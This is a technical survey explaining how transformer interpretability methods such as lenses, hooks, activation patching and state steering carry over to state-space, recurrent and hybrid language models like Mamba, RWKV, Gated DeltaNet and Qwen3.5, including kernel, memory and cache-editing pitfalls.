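# Applying transformer interpretability methods to state-space, recurrent and hybrid language models

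## How recurrent language models differ from transformers

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Interpretability researchers try to explain how the model gets from the text to that prediction by reading the numbers it computes along the way and changing some of them to see how the output changes. Most of their tools come from work on the transformer, an architecture in which an operation called attention gives each token direct access to all the tokens before it.

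Attention gives a transformer direct access to every earlier token, but the computation grows with the square of the text's length, and the memory grows with every token. State-space models such as Mamba and recurrent models such as RWKV avoid both problems by keeping a recurrent state, a fixed-size vector or matrix that holds what the model retains of the earlier text and is updated once per token. Since 2023, such models have matched transformers on ordinary language benchmarks at small and moderate sizes, and several large developers now build hybrids, which contain both attention and recurrent layers. Whether a transformer interpretability tool still works on any of these models depends on the assumptions built into it about the model's internal computation.

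### The transformer layer and the tools that rely on it

A transformer keeps one vector for each token position and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer computes an update and adds it:

$$z_t^{\ell+1} = z_t^{\ell} + F_\ell(z_1^{\ell}, \dots, z_t^{\ell})$$

Here $z_t^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $t$ on entry to layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ stands for everything the layer does. The running sum is called the residual stream. Each layer contains two blocks, and each block adds its output to the stream. The attention block does the token mixing, which is any operation that moves information from one token position to another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) then processes each position separately.

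Attention runs in several heads side by side. A head multiplies the stream vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Leaving out a constant scaling, its output at position $t$ is

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i)}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j)}$$

A softmax makes the weights $a_{t,i}$ positive and makes them sum to 1, so the output is a weighted average of earlier values that gives more weight to tokens whose keys match the query. While generating text, the model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache, which grows with each new token.

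Interpretability tools for transformers rely on the residual stream that every layer adds to, the separate attention heads, and the explicit attention weights between tokens.

Because the layers share a common stream, a vector from the middle of the network has the same format as the vector at the end. The logit lens can therefore turn an intermediate residual vector into a next-token prediction by applying the model's output step early. The tuned lens does the same after passing the vector through a trained linear map. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property of the text from the activations (the numbers inside the network during a run). A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour; state steering adds such a direction to the recurrent state instead. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to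 rebuild activations from a few features in a large learned dictionary.

Because attention heads are separate, researchers can test them one at a time. Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run with the value from another run and measures the change in output. Circuit discovery looks for a small set of components and connections that is enough to perform a task. Edge attribution patching speeds up that search by using gradients to estimate how much every connection matters at once. Fact editing changes a weight matrix so that the model gives a new answer about one fact.

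The attention weights $a_{t,i}$ show directly which earlier tokens a head uses, and an attention map displays these weights. A knock-out stops information from flowing from one token to another and measures how much worse the model performs. In a transformer, this takes little more than setting the relevant weights to zero. Relevance propagation passes a prediction's score backwards through the layers and divides it among the input tokens.

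### A state instead of a cache

The simplest recurrent layer is linear attention, which results from dropping the softmax. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, write it and its successors in one notation, which makes them easy to compare:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

The state $S_t$ is a matrix with one row for each entry of the value and one column for each entry of the key. Each token adds a matrix to the state, here $v_t k_t^\top$, which is called its write. Multiplying the write by a query returns $v_t$ scaled by the dot product of the query and $k_t$. The state therefore stores key–value pairs, all added together in the same matrix.

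Such a memory has limited capacity. If the keys are at right angles to each other, a query equal to one key returns only that key's value. But keys with 128 entries allow only 128 such directions, and pairs stored beyond that limit interfere with others. Linear attention also never removes anything from memory, and it performs well below transformers on language. The later designs all shrink or correct the old state before writing to it.

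Recurrent models usually shrink the old state by multiplying it at each token by a decay factor, or forget gate, which is typically between 0 and 1. Small differences in this factor greatly change how long information lasts. After 100 tokens, about 37 per cent of a write remains with a decay of 0.99, but less than 0.003 per cent remains with a decay of 0.9.

### Mamba and Mamba-2

A state-space model (SSM) carries information about past tokens in a state that it updates by a linear recurrence. In earlier SSMs, the recurrence was the same for every token. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) made the recurrence depend on the input, so that the layer can keep some tokens and skip others. On a task that requires copying tokens spaced randomly among filler, the fixed recurrence reached 56.4 per cent accuracy and the input-dependent one reached 99.8 per cent with the same surrounding block.

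Mamba does not have heads in the transformer's sense. It splits its input into many channels, each carrying a single number per token, and gives each channel a small state of its own:

$$h_{t,e} = \bar A_{t,e} \odot h_{t-1,e} + \bar B_{t,e}\, x_{t,e}, \qquad y_{t,e} = C_t \cdot h_{t,e} + D_e\, x_{t,e}$$

$$\bar A_{t,e} = \exp(\Delta_{t,e} A_e), \qquad \bar B_{t,e} = \Delta_{t,e} B_t$$

The index $t$ counts tokens and $e$ counts channels. Channel $e$ takes the number $x_{t,e}$ as input, outputs the number $y_{t,e}$, and has a state $h_{t,e}$, a vector of $N$ entries. The sign $\odot$ means entrywise multiplication. The learned vector $A_e$ has only negative entries, which keeps every entry of the decay $\bar A_{t,e}$ between 0 and 1. The layer computes $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the current token, and all channels share them; they correspond to attention's key and query, respectively. $D_e$ is a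 learned constant through which the input bypasses the state. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the short formula for $\bar B$ given here. Gu and Dao's own formula, $(\Delta A)^{-1}(\exp(\Delta A) - I)\,\Delta B$, gives nearly the same result when $\Delta$ is small.

The step size $\Delta_{t,e}$ does most of the selecting. The layer computes it for each channel from the current token, and it is always positive. A large step wipes the old state and writes the new token strongly, while a step near zero leaves the state almost as it was. In the simplest case, with one state entry, $A=-1$ and $B=1$, Gu and Dao show that their full rule becomes

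$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\, x_t$$

where $g_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the token. Older recurrent networks used the same kind of gate.

A Mamba layer with 2,048 channels and $N = 16$ state entries per channel keeps 32,768 numbers in its state, regardless of the text's length. Mamba has twice as many channels as its residual stream has entries, so the stream here is 1,024 wide. A standard attention layer on a stream of that width caches 2,048 numbers per token, so its cache reaches 32,768 numbers after 16 tokens.

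The recurrence sits inside a larger block. For each token, a Mamba layer goes through these steps:

1. It normalises the residual vector and projects it to the wider set of channels, twice over: one copy for the main path, one for a gate.
2. On the main path, a short convolution replaces each channel's value with a weighted sum of that channel's values at the current token and the three before it.
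3. A smooth nonlinear function, SiLU, acts on each channel.
4. The recurrence above updates the state and gives an output for each channel.
5. The output gate multiplies that output by SiLU of the second copy from step 1.
6. A final projection returns the result to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds it there.

Mamba mixes information across tokens in two places, the short convolution and the recurrence. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso note that the recurrence comes after the convolution, so putting a corrupted value into the convolution also corrupts what enters the state. Mamba also has no separate MLP. Gu and Dao folded the MLP's role into the Mamba block, and they stack two of these blocks where a transformer would have one attention block and one MLP. Researchers often ask whether attention or the MLP does a certain job in a transformer, but that question has no direct counterpart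 in Mamba.

Mamba-2, which Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, introduced, brings heads back. Each head has a matrix state and a single decay $\alpha_t$ for the whole of it:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

A head is typically 64 or 128 channels wide, whereas in Mamba each channel is effectively its own head. The coarser decay is slightly less flexible, but it makes the core computation two to eight times faster and allows a much larger state. Dao and Gu also compute the decay, keys and queries directly from the block's input, whereas Mamba computes them after the convolution. They also add a normalisation just before the final projection.

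Mamba-2's heads are less independent than a transformer's. In the standard design, all heads in a layer share one key and one query, though a variant splits the heads into groups, each with its own key and query. Heads that share a key and query can differ in the values they store and in how fast those values decay, but the match between query and key is the same for all of them. The normalisation can also cover several heads together, which makes one head's contribution depend on the size of the other heads' outputs.

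### RWKV

RWKV comes from the attention side of the family. Peng, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *Eagle and Finch*, trace its development through three versions. Version 4 keeps a vector state and computes, in each channel, a weighted average of earlier values. A token's weight in that average is the exponential of its key minus a fixed penalty for every token that has passed since. Version 5 (Eagle) moves to several heads with a matrix state each, and version 6 (Finch) makes the decay depend on the input. With the matrices transposed to fit the notation above, versions 5 and 6 follow

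$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(w_t) + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = \left(S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top \mathrm{diag}(u)\right) r_t$$

The vector $w_t$ holds a separate decay for each key entry, and $\mathrm{diag}$ places a vector on the diagonal of a matrix. In version 5, $w$ stays fixed after training, while in version 6 the layer recomputes it at every token. In RWKV, the query $r_t$ is called the receptance. The output uses the state from before the current write, so the learned vector $u$ weights the current token separately.

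Instead of a short convolution, RWKV uses token shift, which blends each position's input with the previous position's input before the layer computes keys, values and other quantities. Token shift is also applied to the input of the channel-mixing block, RWKV's equivalent of the MLP. A transformer's MLP processes each position separately, so removing all attention removes all communication between positions. Removing the equivalent of attention in RWKV would leave some communication through the token shift in the channel-mixing block.

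*RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presented version 7 of RWKV. Yang and colleagues give its update as $S_t = S_{t-1}(\mathrm{diag}(d_t) - a_t b_t^\top) + v_t k_t^\top$, where $d_t$, $a_t$ and $b_t$ are vectors of the same length as the key $k_t$. The extra term, $a_t b_t^\top$, lets a token remove content from the state along a chosen direction, as in Gated DeltaNet.

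### Gated DeltaNet

A Mamba-2 head adds a new pair to its state whatever the state already holds. Suppose two tokens in a row write different values under the same key of length 1. A later query for that key gets back a mixture of both, the older one slightly faded. Gated DeltaNet, the architecture of Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, first looks up what the state holds under the key and writes only the difference. In three steps:

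$$\tilde S_{t-1} = \alpha_t S_{t-1}, \qquad e_t = v_t - \tilde S_{t-1} k_t, \qquad S_t = \tilde S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, e_t k_t^\top$$

The decay $\alpha_t$ shrinks the whole state. The error $e_t$ is the gap between the new value and the one already stored under $k_t$, and the write strength $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, says how much of that gap to close. The output is again $o_t = S_t q_t$. The layer scales keys to length 1, so looking up $k_t$ straight after the update returns $\beta_t v_t + (1-\beta_t)\tilde S_{t-1}k_t$. With $\beta_t$ close to 1, the new value has replaced the old one. Put into a single line, the rule is

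$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Liu and Gu (2026), in *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale*, spell out both gates: each is a bounded function of a learned weighted sum of the layer's current input, with no term for the state.

Yang and colleagues tested what the two mechanisms contribute, using models of 1.3 billion parameters that had to recall one item planted in a long text. Decay hurt recall when the surrounding text was repetitive and there was little to forget. At 8,000 tokens of such text, DeltaNet, which has the correction but no decay, scored 98.8 per cent, Gated DeltaNet 91.8 and Mamba-2 30.4. With 4,000 tokens of real essays as the surrounding text, DeltaNet scored only 18.6 per cent, while Mamba-2 scored 56.2 and Gated DeltaNet 92.2. Gated DeltaNet's score dropped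 to 29.6 per cent at 8,000 tokens of essays, because a fixed-size state still runs out of room.

The correction in Gated DeltaNet makes a single token's influence harder to follow. In Mamba-2, an earlier write is multiplied by one number, the product of the decays since. Mamba has one such number per state entry, and RWKV-5 and 6 have one per key entry. In Gated DeltaNet, the write is instead multiplied by a series of matrices, one for every later token (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *SpectralShift*). Each later token also erases whatever lies along its own key, so two writes made at the same time can survive to quite different degrees, depending on which keys come afterwards.

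The layer also passes queries, keys and values through short convolutions and applies an output gate after the recurrence. A separate MLP follows, as in a transformer. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) revises this design by splitting $\beta_t$ into one gate for erasing and another for writing, and by giving each channel its own decay.

In all of these models, the gates depend on the layer's input and not on the state, so the update is linear in the state. This linearity allows fast parallel training. It also lets researchers unroll the recurrence into a weighted sum over earlier tokens, whose weights form an implicit attention matrix.

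### Hybrids

Recurrent models remain weak at looking up exact details, but adding a few attention layers greatly reduces this weakness. In Yang and colleagues' comparison on six real-world retrieval tasks, a transformer averaged 37.0 per cent, Gated DeltaNet 30.6, and a mix of Gated DeltaNet and attention over a window of 2,000 tokens 39.0. Even a small share of attention layers can help. Dao and Gu trained 48-layer models of 350 million parameters with different numbers of attention layers. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 8.60 with no attention layers, 8.26 with six, and 8.68 for a pure transformer.

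Sequential hybrids alternate recurrent and attention layers. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov et al., 2026) lists two open-weight families of this type, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Jamba interleaves Mamba and attention layers, and Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer, so a 32-layer Qwen3.5 model has 24 recurrent layers and 8 attention layers. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, also open-weight, uses Mamba-2 for most of its token mixing and has only a few attention layers.

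Parallel hybrids run attention and recurrence inside the same layer. Falcon-H1, the third open-weight family that Afendulev and colleagues name, does this with attention and Mamba. Removing or patching a whole layer of Qwen3.5 affects either attention or recurrence, whereas in Falcon-H1 it affects both, and the researcher has to go inside the layer to separate them. Both types of hybrid keep two memories of the text, a KV cache and a recurrent state, which serve different functions.

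Hybrids are now a mainstream choice. Liu and colleagues cite large models with linear-attention layers from Qwen, MiniMax, Kimi and Ant Ling. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, August 2026) describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 125-billion-parameter sequential hybrid that keeps the three-to-one ratio. In a smaller test with 28-layer models, the Qwen Team found that such a hybrid beat a full-attention transformer on eight of nine benchmarks, averaging 53.8 against 49.9. They add that the test does not show which component produced the gain.

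### Which conveniences remain

Nearly all recurrent language models have a residual stream. Mamba, RWKV and Gated DeltaNet layers all add their output to it, just as transformer layers do. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) points out that the lenses conceptually need only this and normalisation at the input of each block, which modern recurrent models share with modern transformers.

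Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is a partial exception because it widens the residual stream to four parallel branches. Each block reads all four through a gate that depends on their contents, and adds its output to each branch in a different proportion. The branches never mix directly, so researchers can still split what a block reads into contributions from earlier blocks. The Qwen Team did this and found that one branch carried early attention outputs across many layers, while the other three carried outputs between nearby layers. To use a probe or steering vector made for a single stream, researchers would first need a rule for choosing among the branches.

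Some recurrent models have heads, as transformers do. In Gated DeltaNet and in RWKV from version 5 on, each head has its own state matrix. Mamba-2 also has heads, but they share keys and queries. Mamba has no heads, only thousands of channels, which are too many and too narrow to examine one by one.

Recurrent layers never compute explicit token-to-token weights. This limits *TokenGate* (2026), a method that speeds up long prompts by dropping unimportant tokens. In attention layers, it works by adjusting the attention scores and removing entries from the KV cache. Qwen3.5's Gated DeltaNet layers have no attention scores, and a single token can't be deleted from their state because the state is one matrix that combines all the tokens. The method therefore leaves some of those layers with a state built from the full prompt. Knock-out experiments have the same problem.

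| Architecture | Stream to which every layer adds | Separate heads | Explicit token-to-token weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mamba | Yes | No; many one-number channels with a shared key and query | No |
| Mamba-2 | Yes | In part; own values and decay, shared key and query | No |
| RWKV-4 | Yes | No; separate channels with a vector state | No |
| RWKV-5 and later | Yes | Yes, each with a matrix state | No |
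| Gated DeltaNet | Yes | Yes, each with a matrix state | No |
| Sequential hybrids (Qwen3.5, Jamba, Nemotron-H) | Yes | Depends on the layer | In attention layers only |
| Parallel hybrids (Falcon-H1) | Yes | Attention heads and recurrent units in the same layer | In the attention part of each layer |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Four branches with a gated read | Depends on the layer | In attention layers only |

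## Reading and changing internal values when the recurrence runs in one GPU kernel

Researchers usually record or replace a value inside a model with a hook, a function that receives the value when the computation reaches a chosen point and can save it or return a different one. Hooks work for any value that the program holds as an ordinary array in GPU memory, such as a residual vector. They usually fail for the recurrent state, because fast implementations compute the state inside a single GPU program, called a kernel, and discard it there.

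### Why the states stay out of reach

A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory on the chip. For most operations other than matrix multiplication, moving numbers between the two takes longer than the arithmetic. A straightforward Mamba layer would move a great many numbers. It would write $\bar A$ and $\bar B$ to main memory for every token, channel and state entry, then write out every state, then read the states back to multiply them by $C$. Mamba's standard kernel fuses these steps:

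1. It loads the inputs $x$, the step sizes $\Delta$, and $A$, $B$ and $C$ into the fast memory.
2. It computes $\bar A$ and $\bar B$ there.
3. It runs the recurrence over the tokens.
4. It multiplies each state by $C$ and writes only the outputs to main memory.

With 16 state entries per channel, the states take 16 times as much space as the outputs. Keeping them on the chip makes the scan 20 to 40 times faster than a standard implementation. Training needs the states again to compute gradients, but the kernel recomputes them instead of storing them. A hook can therefore read the recurrence's inputs and outputs, but not the states in between.

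Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, describe two ways of running such a model: training processes the whole sequence in parallel, while generation goes token by token. The parallel mode relies on the recurrence being linear. One step turns a state $h$ into $a_1 h + b_1$, and two steps in a row make another step of the same form:

$$a_2(a_1 h + b_1) + b_2 = (a_2 a_1)\,h + (a_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

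The kernel can therefore combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, instead of computing the states one after another. Kernels for Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet usually split the text into chunks. They compute a state only at each chunk boundary and get the outputs inside the chunk by matrix multiplication, so most of the individual states never exist. Mamba-2's original code passes some intermediate results through the GPU's main memory, but PyTorch has since presented a fused kernel for processing prompts.

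### MambaLens

The most direct workaround is to replace the kernel with a plain loop over tokens. Phylliida, in *Mamba Lens*, did this for Mamba in a port of TransformerLens, a library that attaches hooks to transformers. MambaLens names every point at which a hook can go. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used these six in their study of mamba-370m, a Mamba model with 370 million parameters:

| Hook point | Value at that point | Numbers per token and layer | Use in the study |
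|---|---|---|---|
| Layer input | Copy of the residual vector | 1,024 | Patching the input of one layer |
| Input projection | Channel values before the convolution | 2,048 | Removing a layer's access to earlier tokens |
| Convolution | Channel values after the convolution | 2,048 | Testing which nearby token the convolution draws on |
| SSM input | The same values after SiLU | 2,048 | Swapping one name's representation for another's |
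| State at a position | Recurrent state after that token | 32,768 | Patching the state |
| Output projection | What the layer adds to the residual stream | 1,024 | Removing a layer or patching its output |

The hook at the layer input acts on a copy of the residual vector. Changing the vector itself would also affect every later layer through the residual stream, so the experiment would no longer test one layer. Other hooks give access to the step size, $\bar A$, $\bar B$, $C$ and the output gate.

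The state needs a separate hook for each token, so the number of hooks depends on the prompt's length, and MambaLens creates them at the start of each run. Phylliida demonstrates them on two prompts that differ only in whether Emma or Shelby gives away an apple. For every layer and position, the script runs the model on one prompt, replaces a single state with the matching state from the other prompt, and measures how far the prediction moves towards the other name. The loop continues from the replaced state, so the change affects later tokens too. A 15-token prompt takes 720 runs in a model with 48 layers.

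Users can switch the fast kernels back on, but doing so removes some hooks. The fast scan removes access to $\bar A$, $\bar B$ and the states. The fast convolution removes the convolution hook because its kernel applies SiLU in the same step.

Hooks can also expose quirks of a particular model. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found that mamba-370m's convolution reaches back only two tokens, although the architecture allows three. It always gives zero weight to the token three places back, probably because of a bug in the training code.

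### How much memory the states take

The configuration of mamba-370m has 48 layers, a residual stream 1,024 wide, 2,048 channels per layer and 16 state entries per channel. Each 32-bit number takes 4 bytes, so storing every state for 1,000 tokens takes

$$48 \times 2{,}048 \times 16 \times 1{,}000 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 6.3 \text{ GB}$$

The residual vectors at the same layers take about 0.2 GB, 1/32 as much as the states. The model's weights take about 1.5 GB at the same precision. Saving every hooked value takes even more memory than saving the states alone, because $\bar A$ and $\bar B$ are each as large as the states.

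| What the researcher stores for 1,000 tokens | Numbers per token and layer | Memory for 48 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Residual vectors | 1,024 | 0.20 GB |
| $x$, $\Delta$ and $B$, from which the states can be rebuilt | 4,112 | 0.79 GB |
| States | 32,768 | 6.29 GB |
| States, $\bar A$ and $\bar B$ | 98,304 | 18.87 GB |

Storing a single layer's states takes only 0.13 GB, which is practical for an experiment that has already chosen a layer to study. Matrix states take more memory. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) uses Qwen3.5-0.8B, whose Gated DeltaNet layers have 16 heads, each with a 128 by 128 state. Storing the states of one such layer takes about 1 GB for 1,000 tokens.

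### Rebuilding states and stepping through tokens

Researchers can avoid most of this storage by saving the inputs to the recurrence and computing states from them when needed. For Mamba, they save $x$, $\Delta$ and $B$ during a fast run and later apply the update rule up to the token of interest. This takes extra computation, which they can limit by also saving a full state every hundred tokens or so and starting from the last one before that token. FlashInfer, a library of GPU kernels, includes a function that computes the state at a chosen token from an older state and a buffer of saved inputs.

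The saved inputs must be the values that the kernel uses. In the Mamba code of vLLM, a library for serving language models, the projection that produces the step size leaves out its bias, and the scan kernel adds it later. A hook on the projection therefore records a value without the bias, and states rebuilt from it will decay at the wrong rate.

Rebuilding also offers a way to change a state without slowing down the kernel. Because the gates do not depend on the state, a change $\delta h_{s,e}$ to the state of channel $e$ after token $s$ leaves every later write and decay in that layer as it was. The layer's output at a later token $t$ changes by exactly

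$$\delta y_{t,e} = C_t \cdot \left(\bar A_{t,e} \odot \cdots \odot \bar A_{s+1,e} \odot \delta h_{s,e}\right)$$

A researcher can add this amount to the output of the recurrence and let the rest of the model run normally. Young derives the same property for Gated DeltaNet, where a matrix for each later token replaces $\bar A$.

Researchers can also run the prompt one token at a time, as the model does when generating text. The current state is then in the cache after every step, where they can read or replace it. This uses the model's own code but gives up parallel processing, so a 1,000-token prompt takes 1,000 successive passes through the model. Some kernels can save the states as they run. NVIDIA's *core.ssm.ops.mamba_ssm* accepts an optional buffer for the state after every token, but this again requires enough memory to hold every state.

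### Library support in 2026

Older versions of TransformerLens rewrote each supported model in the library's own transformer code. Version 3.0, announced in April 2026 (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*), instead keeps the original code from Hugging Face's Transformers library and attaches hooks to its parts. It covers 48 architectures, but Larson describes its support for state-space and hybrid models as "rough, proof-of-concept implementations".

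For Mamba, TransformerLens provides hooks on the projections and the convolution. For Mamba-2, it provides them on the input and output projections, the convolution and the inner normalisation. It has no hook on the recurrent state in either model. Keeping the original code avoids errors from rewriting the model, but it also keeps the original kernels, and hooks can't reach the values inside them.

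Support for Qwen3.5 goes further. TransformerLens' *gated_delta_net module* rewrites the layer's computation for prompts and adds hooks for the queries, keys, values, write strength, decay and output of the recurrence, but again not for the state. While the model generates text, the module returns to Hugging Face's code, and only the hooks on the layer's input and output still work. An experiment that tracks the write strength during an answer would therefore record nothing after the prompt. The hooks capture the queries and keys before the kernel scales them to length 1, so anyone rebuilding the state must scale them first.

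The same module can build an approximate implicit attention matrix. According to the TransformerLens documentation, the unscaled queries and keys distort the result. The documented formula also leaves out Gated DeltaNet's correction and multiplies each write only by the decays that come after it.

Another library, nnsight, lets researchers intervene on any PyTorch model without special code for each architecture. It cannot read or change values inside a fused kernel, because PyTorch treats the kernel as a single operation. Researchers can instead hook the kernel's inputs and outputs, or replace the kernel with a loop.

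Two smaller projects are built for models with recurrent layers. *recurrentlens* runs on Hugging Face's version of Mamba and can train sparse autoencoders, by default on the output projection. *hybridlens* is for hybrid models such as Jamba, but its 2026 alpha release did not yet implement model loading, activation capture or steering.

### Editing the cache between two parts of a prompt

Researchers can also keep the fast kernel unchanged and intervene between two calls to the model. They run the first part of a prompt, edit the cache, then run the rest from the edited cache. Afendulev and colleagues use this method to separate the roles of attention and recurrence in hybrids. It takes little compute, but each split in the prompt gives access to the states at only one position.

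A short convolution keeps its last few inputs in a separate buffer, which Afendulev and colleagues carry or drop together with the recurrent state. If a researcher replaced only the state, the final tokens of the old text would still affect the new run through the convolution.

Qwen3.5's Gated DeltaNet code overwrites the state in place, which can spoil experiments that reuse a saved cache. Suppose a researcher processes a text once, saves the cache, and asks the same question twice, first normally and then with an intervention. The first run changes the saved state, so the second run starts from a state that already includes the question. Young avoids this by making a full copy of the cache for each condition. Assigning the state to a second variable does not help, because both variables point to the same array. Overwriting can also spoil simple recording, because every entry in a list of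 saved references may point to the final state.

The gated-delta kernel from Modular, an AI software company, also changes the recurrent state in place and returns no separate copy. Each update erases the old state, whereas with a KV cache a researcher can usually undo a run by removing the newest entries.

Afendulev and colleagues describe a more misleading error. Much public code for hybrids uses a restored state only when the next input is a single token. If the second part of the prompt arrives as a block, the code silently ignores the restored state and starts from zero. The model then answers as if it had never seen the first part, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the state held no useful information. Researchers can avoid this by passing the restored state to the kernel as its starting state or by feeding in the second part token by token.

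Cache-editing code also becomes outdated quickly. *Release v5.5.0* of Hugging Face's Transformers, from April 2026, introduced new cache classes for Mamba and hybrid models, and its notes include instructions for users to replace their earlier workarounds.

### Checking an instrumented model

With no intervention active, the instrumented model should give the same logits (the scores it converts to next-token probabilities) as the original. According to TransformerLens, its Mamba and Mamba-2 versions match Hugging Face's output bit for bit, and it has 81 tests for them. Its general benchmark leaves out state-space models because it assumes a transformer's structure. A rewritten loop such as the one in MambaLens adds numbers in a different order from the fused kernel, so small rounding differences are normal.

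Matching logits show that the hooks have not disturbed the model, but a hook can still return the wrong quantity. The unscaled keys in Qwen3.5 and the missing bias in vLLM would pass this test. A stricter test is to rebuild a state from the hooked values and compare it with the cached state after a token-by-token run. For cache editing, running the prompt in parts and restoring the unchanged cache between them should give the same answer as running the prompt whole.

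An intervention on the state is also only informative if the state can affect the model's output. To check this, Afendulev and colleagues run the second part of the prompt once with the restored state and once with a state of zeros, then measure the largest difference in any logit. For one model, the difference was 0.0000 when they fed in the second part as a block, which showed that the computation wasn't using the state. The difference rose to 12.1 when they fed in the tokens one at a time. They discard every run that fails this check.

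Ordinary controls can miss the fault. In one experiment, Afendulev and colleagues take the KV cache from one text and the recurrent state from another, while the control takes both from the same text. The control can still give the right answer when the code drops the state, because the KV cache alone is enough to produce it. They therefore insist on running the check in the same code path, model class and library version as the experiment. They also read the raw outputs before scoring them, because some models produce fluent but degraded text under a newer library version than the one their code was written for.

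## Lenses, probes and steering vectors on Mamba and RWKV

Lenses, probes and steering vectors are the easiest tools to carry over to recurrent models because, in their usual form, they need only the residual stream. Ordinary hooks can read and change it while the fast kernels keep running. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, ran the first direct test by repeating three transformer experiments on Mamba and on versions 4 and 5 of RWKV. They also added their own method, state steering. The recurrent models had at most 7 billion parameters and contained no attention. The team excluded StripedHyena, an early hybrid, because it does contain attention.

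### Logit lens and tuned lens

To get from the residual vector at layer $\ell$ to the final logits, the model adds the updates still to come, normalises the result and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{logits} = \mathrm{Norm}\Big(z^{\ell} + \sum_{j=\ell}^{L} u^{j}\Big)\, W_U$$

Here $u^j$ is layer $j$'s update and $L$ is the last layer. The logit lens sets the remaining updates to zero. The tuned lens also passes the vector through a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$, which researchers train separately for each layer so that the lens's prediction comes as close as possible to the model's final one:

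$$\text{LogitLens}(z^\ell) = \mathrm{Norm}(z^\ell)\, W_U, \qquad \text{TunedLens}_\ell(z^\ell) = \mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell z^\ell + b_\ell)\, W_U$$

Neither formula depends on how a layer computes its update, so both lenses apply to any model that adds each layer's update to the residual stream and normalises only the input to each block. The original 2017 transformer did not meet this condition because it normalised the stream after every addition.

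The logit lens can be inaccurate even when a model meets the condition. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), it works reasonably well on GPT-2 but extracts little of use from the GPT-Neo family, and it struggles with BLOOM and the smallest OPT model. These are all transformers, so a poor result on a recurrent model may not be due to the recurrence.

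Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three Mamba models, with 790 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and for a 3-billion-parameter RWKV-4. These models and the Pythia transformers used for comparison were all trained on the Pile, a large public text collection. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth, as in transformers.

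Mamba differed from the other models in its early layers, where the logit lens had much higher perplexity than on RWKV-4. The two were similar in later layers. Mamba ties its embeddings, using the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores. Before the first layer, the residual stream contains only the current token's embedding $e_x$. The logit lens scores each vocabulary token $w$ by the dot product of the normalised $e_x$ with $e_w$, which is usually highest when $w$ is the current token. Early in the network, the lens therefore returns the input token instead of a prediction of the next one.

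Mamba's tuned lenses also had higher perplexity than those of RWKV-4 and Pythia at the same relative depth, for every model size. Paulo and colleagues suspect that the tied embeddings are the cause here too. That explanation is less convincing for the tuned lens, because its trained map could learn to turn the current token's embedding into a prediction of the next token.

### A lens for the recurrent state

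Both lenses read only the stream, so they miss anything that a layer keeps in its state and has not yet written out. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, built a lens for the state as well. They started from the Jacobian lens, which other researchers had introduced for transformers earlier in 2026. It replaces the tuned lens's trained map with an average derivative:

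$$J^{z}_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial Z}{\partial z^{\ell}_t}\right], \qquad J^{s}_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial Z}{\partial s^{\ell}_t}\right]$$

$Z$ is the sum of the final-layer residual vectors at the current and later tokens, and $s^\ell_t$ is the recurrent state written out as one long vector. Each entry of $J$ is the average effect of a small change in one entry of the residual stream or state on one entry of $Z$. Multiplying a state by $J^{s}_\ell$ gives a vector in the same space as the final-layer residual vectors, which the model's output step can turn into token scores. The average is over 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens.

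The test prompts each involve a known intermediate concept that is not itself the answer. One asks what lies across the northern border of the US state where the Space Needle stands. The answer is Canada, and the concept is Seattle, which the prompt never names. For each concept, Wang and Reid took its best rank in the vocabulary at any layer, and converted the ranks into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every concept reached first place. These are the scores for Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters:

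| Task | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens on stream | Jacobian lens on state | Stream and state combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | 0.379 | 0.441 | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
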